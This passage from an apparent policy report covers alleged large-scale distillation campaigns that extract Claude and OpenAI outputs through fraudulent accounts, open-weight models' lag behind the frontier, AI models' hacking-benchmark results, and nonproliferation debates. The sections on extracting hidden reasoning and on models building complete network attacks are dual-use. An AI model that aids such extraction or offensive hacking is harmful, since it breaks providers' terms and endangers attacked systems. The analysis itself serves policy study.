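Even so, distillation seems to help followers more than the speedrun has. At the middle rate of falling costs used earlier, a threefold saving puts a follower about nine months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and a sixfold saving about fifteen months. The same calculation gave four to seven months for all the speedrun's inventions together. But distillation, unlike an optimizer, helps this much only while a clearly better teacher model is available.

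### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although it doesn't sell access in China. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs.

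In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, which ran from 22 April to 5 June. The table covers both of Anthropic's disclosures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
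| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compiles these figures. SCSP is an American think tank that approaches the subject from a national security standpoint and wants to protect the US lead, but it cautions that the counts are allegations by one company, Anthropic, and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the firms it accuses and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting chip exports.

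The US government has made the same charge. A White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: the four Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported.

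OpenAI's public accusation against Moonshot followed on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by the time OpenAI ended the operation on 28 July. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but it published no evidence for the attribution and was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

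The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a company gained. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150–400 billion tokens, many times the 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets. He thought that was enough to improve a model noticeably, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model. He may well be right about the whole model, but a small, well-chosen set could still improve a single skill, since s1 got much better at mathematics with only 1,000 examples.

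### How much of the catch-up it explains

US officials accused Moonshot of using copied outputs to build Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for this and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The dates don't settle whether K3 was trained on Claude's outputs. Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. That was far too late to shape most of K3's pre-training, but it left enough time to collect Fable 5's answers and fine-tune on them. K3's developers could have been collecting answers from earlier versions of Claude for much longer. The campaign that OpenAI described can't have contributed much to K3, because it peaked a week after K3's release.

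The longer record is evidence against distillation being the core of Chinese progress. SCSP shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of many benchmarks shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The security agencies date the extraction campaigns from late 2024, after most of that catching up had happened. By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about 9 points. But Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. SCSP also says that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

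The case against copying playing a large role comes mainly from people who train models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For that, a company has to build its own varied practice tasks and reliable automatic checks, which are the hard parts. R1-Zero learned to reason without any copied solutions. Beren also points out that American laboratories pay human experts to write out their reasoning. He thinks Chinese laboratories copy Claude because it's cheaper, and could pay experts at home if they lost access. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models, so he knows the practice well but has some reason to defend it.

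American companies also adopt Chinese methods and models. NVIDIA took up the Muon optimizer after Moonshot's fixes, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This shows that Chinese developers have real engineering skill, though a skilled company can still gain a lot from training on a competitor's outputs.

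tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, are more interested in what would happen if American companies slowed down to work on safety. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and other channels. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it seems relatively fixable.

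A simple calculation shows why distillation's share of the follower's progress matters. Suppose the follower is six months behind and moving as fast as the leader. If the leader halves its speed and nothing else changes, the follower catches up in 12 months. If the leader also cuts off distillation, and distillation supplied 10% of the follower's progress, catching up takes 15 months. If it supplied 30%, catching up takes 30 months, because the follower gains only a fifth of a month on the leader each month.

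If Beren is right, the follower would soon replace some of the lost data, so the true delay would be shorter. By contrast, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US has room to slow down mainly because it has about nine times China's AI compute, which would be true however much distillation contributes.

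Distillation probably saves Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, especially new ones that only one or two closed models have. But distillation doesn't explain how they came to train strong base models and run reinforcement learning at scale.

### How distillation and public races combine

The usefulness of copied answers depends on the model trained on them, and efficient public recipes reduce the compute needed to build that model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens of copied answers. Training Kimi K2 on that many additional tokens would take less than 1% as much compute as its pre-training did. If Muon nearly halved K2's pre-training compute, as Moonshot's smaller tests suggest, it saved roughly 140 times the compute that the extra training would need. Muon does little for the fine-tuning itself, so the race helps followers by letting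 them afford a better model to fine-tune.

Distillation and race results also differ in whom they help. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute go four times as far, the effective gap shrinks from 10:1 to 2.5:1. If both companies then adopt a race result that doubles efficiency, the gap stays at 2.5:1, but the follower's next model costs half as much to train.

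If a company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, anyone can download that model or use it as a teacher. Having the weights also lets them use the original distillation method, which trains the student on the teacher's full output probabilities. Followers have little need of a closed teacher for skills in which several open models are already strong, such as mathematics.

### What providers do about it

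Providers look for patterns that distinguish copying from normal use, such as huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Anthropic has built automatic detectors, tightened identity checks for the kinds of account copiers abused most, and begun sharing warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. OpenAI banned the accounts it caught in July, made its sign-up controls stricter and fixed the flaw that had exposed the reasoning.

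Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, leaves copiers with only the final answers. Google soon did the same with Gemini, probably because it feared distillation. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how a model reached its answer.

Legal measures have mattered less. Providers' terms have long prohibited using outputs to build competing models, but in February 2026 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that nobody had acted against the smaller developers who did so. He thinks stopping distillation completely is close to impossible while the best models are available through an API. A provider could restrict its strongest model to its own products or selected customers, but it would give up revenue, and Lambert doubts any leading laboratory will restrict access this way soon.

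So far, these defences show little sign of deterring copying. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began two months after Anthropic announced its countermeasures, and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. OpenAI took four weeks to stop the July operation, which was growing quickly by then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and listed a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on their developers. Export controls are another pressure, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much the crackdown contributed.

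## How far open models trail the frontier

Ahmed's nine-month figure is a forecast. A few days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the frontier. Measurements of the gap range from two to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines catching up and which tests it uses.

### From a score to a number of days

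To compute a lag, take an open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. Then

lag = date of measurement − release date of that closed model

Raschka uses an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released the weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December.

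The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the measured lag depends on the date of measurement. If a better open-weight model comes out every 60 days and each is 64 days behind at release, the lag climbs from 64 days to 124 before the next release and averages 94. A study that measures the lag at release could therefore report about two months, while one that averages it over time could report about three for the same models.

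A lag in days also doesn't measure how far the leaders have advanced since. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days if Claude had scored 340 or 500.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores could be due to chance. Under this rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up in July 2024 with a score of 128, against 130 for the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raschka, who uses a different index and makes no allowance for chance, estimates that the same model was 71 days behind.

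In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the year so far. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. It would have been six months if the open-weight model had been required to score higher outright. The six-month figure fits better with Epoch AI's finding that the closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, since at that rate it takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

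*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It counts the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold, such as 50% or 55%, to when an open-weight model passes the same one. Across about 110 such pairs, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, but eight to ten months on private ones.

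Two estimates cover hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated attacks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) published scores in *The Epoch Brief* from a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162).

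| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average for 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
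| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |

The two cyber estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for two months. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind them when Z.ai announced it on 14 August. AISI measured from release date to release date and found a similar gap for GLM-5.2.

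### Whether the gap is closing

These numbers don't show a lasting trend. The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval and the averaging method changed. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew, on both public and private benchmarks. The gap between American and Chinese models on SCSP's index followed the same pattern.

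The gap narrowed in cyber skills, however. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. Raschka's figures go up and down, and include lags at release of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) suggest that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how it was done and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. By their count, open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves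 with each era.

Three eras are very little evidence for a trend, and the result depends on debatable choices. Raschka's index and *How far behind are open models?* both have DeepSeek-R1 matching the first version of o1 after 130 days, or 4.3 months. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, R1 was 12 points short of o1, so they dated the match to the updated R1 released in May 2025. On their tests for the latest era, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If they had used 4.3 months for o1 and six for GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would have grown.

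### What the tests leave out

A model can score well on a benchmark because its developer tuned it for that benchmark. The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more, or are less careful to keep test questions out of their training text. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of how far open models trail may therefore be too low.

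Some of the difference may not be real, though. Private testers often use outside hosting firms for Chinese models to keep their questions confidential, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test counted as private, and ARC-AGI's makers have to send their questions to closed developers' servers to test their models. This access could inflate closed models' scores, and the two tests and their harder versions make up four of the eight private benchmarks. The lag on truly unseen questions may therefore be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

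The lag could be longer on ordinary work. *How far behind are open models?* suggests, without much data, that the big closed developers learn more from paying customers and focus less on benchmarks. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet their company still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart.

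The choice of benchmark can also change the ranking. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but on a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Kimi scores 16.7% and Fable scores 32.2%. This gap may have more to do with which developers trained their models for this kind of work than with whether the weights are public. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model that ties with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, scores only 16.1% on the same tax test.

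### Models that come out late

Every lag in the table starts on the day a closed model became available, but its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Open-weight developers hold their models back too, so the correction is

lag between finished models = published lag + closed model's wait − open model's wait

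If a closed model was released 114 days after its training ended and an open-weight model 30 days after, a published lag of 64 days between their releases would become 148 days when measured from the end of training. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable 5. They point out that such delays aren't new and so don't explain why the published lag would shrink over time.

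The release date of an open-weight model can also be ambiguous. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Raschka counts from the day the weights appear, which is the right date for anyone who wants to run or modify the model independently, but the lag was shorter for customers who only wanted to use it through Moonshot's service.

Some closed models never reach the general public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users in April 2026, so it isn't in Raschka's comparison of publicly available models. If Mythos Preview already had the general ability of Claude Fable 5, Amazon's Ergo was more than seven months behind at its release, rather than slightly under six.

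### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

All the lags so far are measured backward, from an open-weight model to the earlier closed model it matched. Someone preparing for a dangerous capability wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match a closed model that exists now. This forward lag equals the backward one only if open and closed models improve at the same rate. With a gap of 8 points and a closed frontier that rises 14 points a year, the backward lag is about seven months. Open-weight models will need almost ten months to reach today's frontier if they gain 10 points a year, but less than five if they gain 20.

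A forward-looking study also has to account for closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. If it leaves them out, its average lag will be too short because it counts only the quick catch-ups.

Mythos Preview is a good test because its cyber skills were a clear jump. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI estimates that the attack, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In a follow-up AISI test, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. When AISI published its estimate of four to seven months in July, it warned that the estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models could repeat such a jump.

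In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

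GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. GLM-5.2 had scored 24% on ExploitBench, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. It also reports CyberGym scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. CyberGym is less useful than ExploitBench for judging whether the two models are equal, because scores in the mid-eighties leave little room for a better model to score higher. ExploitBench tests the harder task of building a complete attack, and even GLM-5.3 is far from the maximum score.

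Researchers at Anthropic concluded in September that open-weight models had reached this level. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic may have an interest in stressing the danger of models from Z.ai, a competitor. Epoch AI's cyber index scores GLM-5.3 at 160, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the five-point difference may not be meaningful.

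An open-weight model that could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview therefore took about four months to appear, and the evidence supports a near match by August. In late October, more than six months after Mythos Preview appeared, no open-weight model had yet equaled its score on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that comparison and may well have closed the remaining gap, since its general score is higher than that of Ergo, which had already reached the level of Claude Fable 5. But general scores can't establish that it matches Mythos Preview at hacking.

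By then the closed frontier had advanced. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the cyber index in October. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy is a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in.

### Who can run the weights

Anyone can download Ergo, but few people own a machine that can run it well. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. The smaller number determines how much calculation a token takes. But the next token may need a different 55 billion, so all the parameters have to be in memory:

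memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits, Ergo's weights take up 2.2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 28 chips at 16 bits, 14 at 8 bits, and seven at 4 bits, which loses some quality. At 4 bits, a standard server with eight H100s could hold the model, with 90 gigabytes left over for the text it is working on. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, that server costs $24 an hour. A model with two trillion parameters would need two of these servers at 4 bits.

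That is expensive for a hobbyist, but a company, a government or a criminal group with some money can easily afford it. Keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory is cheaper but slower. At 4 bits each, 55 billion parameters take up 27.5 gigabytes, and the computer has to read about that much for every token. At 200 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most seven tokens a second for a single user.

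Most users don't need their own hardware, because hosting firms run the popular open-weight models and charge low prices by the token. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of these firms, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also clearly weaker, so these figures don't show what the same result would cost with each model.

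A hosting firm can still refuse a customer or keep records of what the customer does, but not when the model runs on the person's own graphics card. A good consumer card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, which holds about 48 to 64 billion parameters at 4 bits and nothing else, and Ergo is around 20 times too large to fit.

For a consumer card, then, the relevant lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a given level and a much smaller model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an August 2025 estimate of a year or less. If that still holds and applies to hacking, a model with the skills of Mythos Preview could run on a home computer by about April 2027. However, the distilled versions of R1 suggest that small models may take longer to match skills that depend on a lot of knowledge.

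Organisations that can rent a server have thus been getting near-frontier capabilities within two to ten months, depending on the test, and people with a single consumer GPU have been getting them within about a year.

### What caused the catch-up

None of these lags shows how the followers caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 64 days behind whether Moonshot built it with public methods, its own ideas, more chips or answers copied from Claude. The lag would have been shorter if Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a month later.

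Comparing two models from the same developer can narrow down the cause. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, its ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months without a larger model, a better pre-training optimizer, or any other new pre-training recipe from a public race. Such recipes may still have made the base model cheaper to train. The comparison can't separate Z.ai's own reinforcement learning from distillation, because both are part of post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at this work after building GLM models since 2021.

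Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64, although both companies could read every speedrun record and every paper on Muon. Published methods therefore can't explain the difference by themselves. The companies differ in budget, staff, goals and possibly their use of copied answers, and this comparison can't show which of these factors mattered.

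Researchers could isolate the effect of distillation by looking at skills that only a restricted model has. If followers catch up mainly by copying, they should take longer to match those skills than skills they can copy from a public model. Mythos Preview is an imperfect test because GPT-5.5, which had some of the same abilities, was public from late April, and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Z.ai could have learned from either before it announced GLM-5.3 in August.

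The effect of public races is harder to isolate in this way because everyone gets the results at the same time, leaving no comparison group of developers without them. Measuring the effect would take controlled runs in which a developer trains two models on the same data with the same compute, using methods from a race for only one of them. Moonshot's comparison of Muon with AdamW did this for one method. To convert the savings into months of lag, researchers would also need to know whether the closed laboratories were already using something equally good.

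## What cheaper training does to nonproliferation

By autumn 2026, anyone who could rent a server could run an open-weight model with hacking skills close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users in April. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability like this from most actors. Governments have long applied it to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the cost of building those hasn't fallen several-fold every year.

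### The case for denying access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for extending nonproliferation to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They also want states to limit what terrorists can do, because terrorists are less predictable.

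Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had little expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI model could supply the expertise that such a group lacks. They also think attackers have the advantage in the areas that worry them most. A new pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a treatment, and power and water systems often run unpatched software for years. They would restrict technology that could help attackers cause a catastrophe, but not technology that mainly helps defenders.

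The strategy has three pillars:

- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Sellers would need a licence for each buyer, inspectors would check that the chips are where they should be, and the chips themselves could report their location or shut down if someone moved them.
- **Information security** means keeping model weights and sensitive research away from terrorists and disloyal staff.
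- **AI security** means building safeguards into models that the public can use. Developers would filter dangerous requests and check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user couldn't.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium because they think compute is the main thing that determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, the same number of smuggled chips can be used to train increasingly dangerous models.

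### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied to them in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could help terrorists cause mass casualties, but objects that the proposed policy's goal gets harder to achieve every year.

She distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is the most advanced models at any given time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is progressing can watch the few developers with the largest training runs, which keep getting more expensive. A fixed-capability target is a set level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through an attack on the power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive to train, but later ones cost much less, so the government has to watch more developers, including smaller ones.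 Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

Toner asks readers to imagine that building a bomb took less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors could at first track the large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

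The number of chips needed also falls. Suppose training a model with a given capability first takes 10^26 operations, and an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Training the model in 100 days then takes about 29,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it takes about 1,100 of the same chips after three years, 40 after six, and eight after seven and a half. Toner's own example of something that export controls can't prevent is eight chips in a basement.

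Real uranium is easier to control than Toner's imaginary uranium. Gas centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide, but every new bomb still needs kilograms more fissile material. AI is harder to control than either, because once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train it. But the largest open-weight models still need a server to run, so chip controls will have some effect on who can use them privately until much smaller models match them.

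Toner and the authors she criticises agree more than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives society time to become more resilient. She also supports modest delays, such as developers keeping new frontier models closed at first, because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare. They still disagree about how much to invest in denying access, given that it works only for a limited time. Toner would put most of the effort into preparing, though she admits that this could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years.

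### What strict enforcement would require

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the argument further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are concerned about "extraordinary" interventions, meaning measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

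Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan think that it was enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. A government determined to stop a capability from spreading would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and even API access, and probably license new releases. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop.

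They also consider the policy brittle. If it were the main defence, "a single technical breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train" could undo it, and a country that had neglected other protections would suffer more damage. They would rather fund better security in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Their historical evidence is weaker for hacking in 2026. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited from these tools even though attackers could download them too. But those tools mostly find flaws, while Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can also turn flaws into complete attacks. Defenders may still benefit more than attackers, but experience with the earlier tools doesn't establish that they will.

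Some people accept that dangerous models will spread by default and conclude that governments must do more. On this view, secrecy and chip controls only delay the spread, because other countries will build their own chips and find the same methods. A lasting solution would need the great powers to enforce limits on everyone else. The great powers would have good reason to do so, since no government wants terrorists to have cheap weapons of mass destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons material after the Soviet Union collapsed. They hope China will track its AI chips out of similar self-interest.

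The incentive is real, but there may not be enough time to reach an agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first bomb, while an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview in about four months. That model came from a Chinese company, so an agreement would require Beijing to stop its own developers from publishing some of their best work. Toner's argument also applies to an alliance of superpowers, which would have to police smaller and smaller computing clusters around the world. An agreement seems more plausible after a serious attack, but by then the weights of many capable models would already be public.

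### Chip export controls

Export controls are much better suited to limiting who can reach the frontier than to stopping the spread of a fixed level of capability. Toner thinks they can realistically reduce the number of countries and companies able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise consider them a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, since people can get those capabilities through open weights or an API.

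In 2026 the controls still seemed to be slowing Chinese developers. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. Ahmed lists export controls and the immaturity of China's own chip technology among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. This evidence is indirect, because no one can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips.

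A follower with a ninth of the leader's compute can't easily make up the difference with better methods. Its methods would have to be nine times as efficient as the leader's, which is two years of progress at a threefold yearly gain, and it would have to keep them from the leader. To match an older capability, the follower only needs its own training to become more efficient. Controls can therefore help preserve a lead without stopping the spread of what the leaders could do last year.

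Scarce chips are often said to push Chinese companies to become more efficient, and some of the evidence fits. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, and Moonshot did much of the work of making Muon usable for large models. But American companies also work hard on efficiency, even though they don't face these restrictions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes them spending large amounts of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to an expensive run.

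A company short of chips has more reason to look for more efficient training methods but less capacity to test them, so scarcity could either speed up or slow down efficiency gains. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so if scarcity does lead to more efficient ones, export controls meant to hold back China could slightly lower training costs for everyone, including groups that no export rule was designed to stop.

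### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and describes the three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws don't ban models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but a stricter regime could use a similar threshold to determine which models need permission.

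Such a threshold misses some leading models. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Willison (2025) had already reported Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below that level and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

To see how quickly a threshold goes out of date, suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and the law covers models above T. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a new model can have the capability and stay below the line after

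years = ln(C / T) / ln a

Chip prices don't enter the formula, because the law counts operations and not dollars.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | C = 2 × 10^26, T = 10^26 | C = 10^27, T = 10^26 | C = 10^27, T = 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
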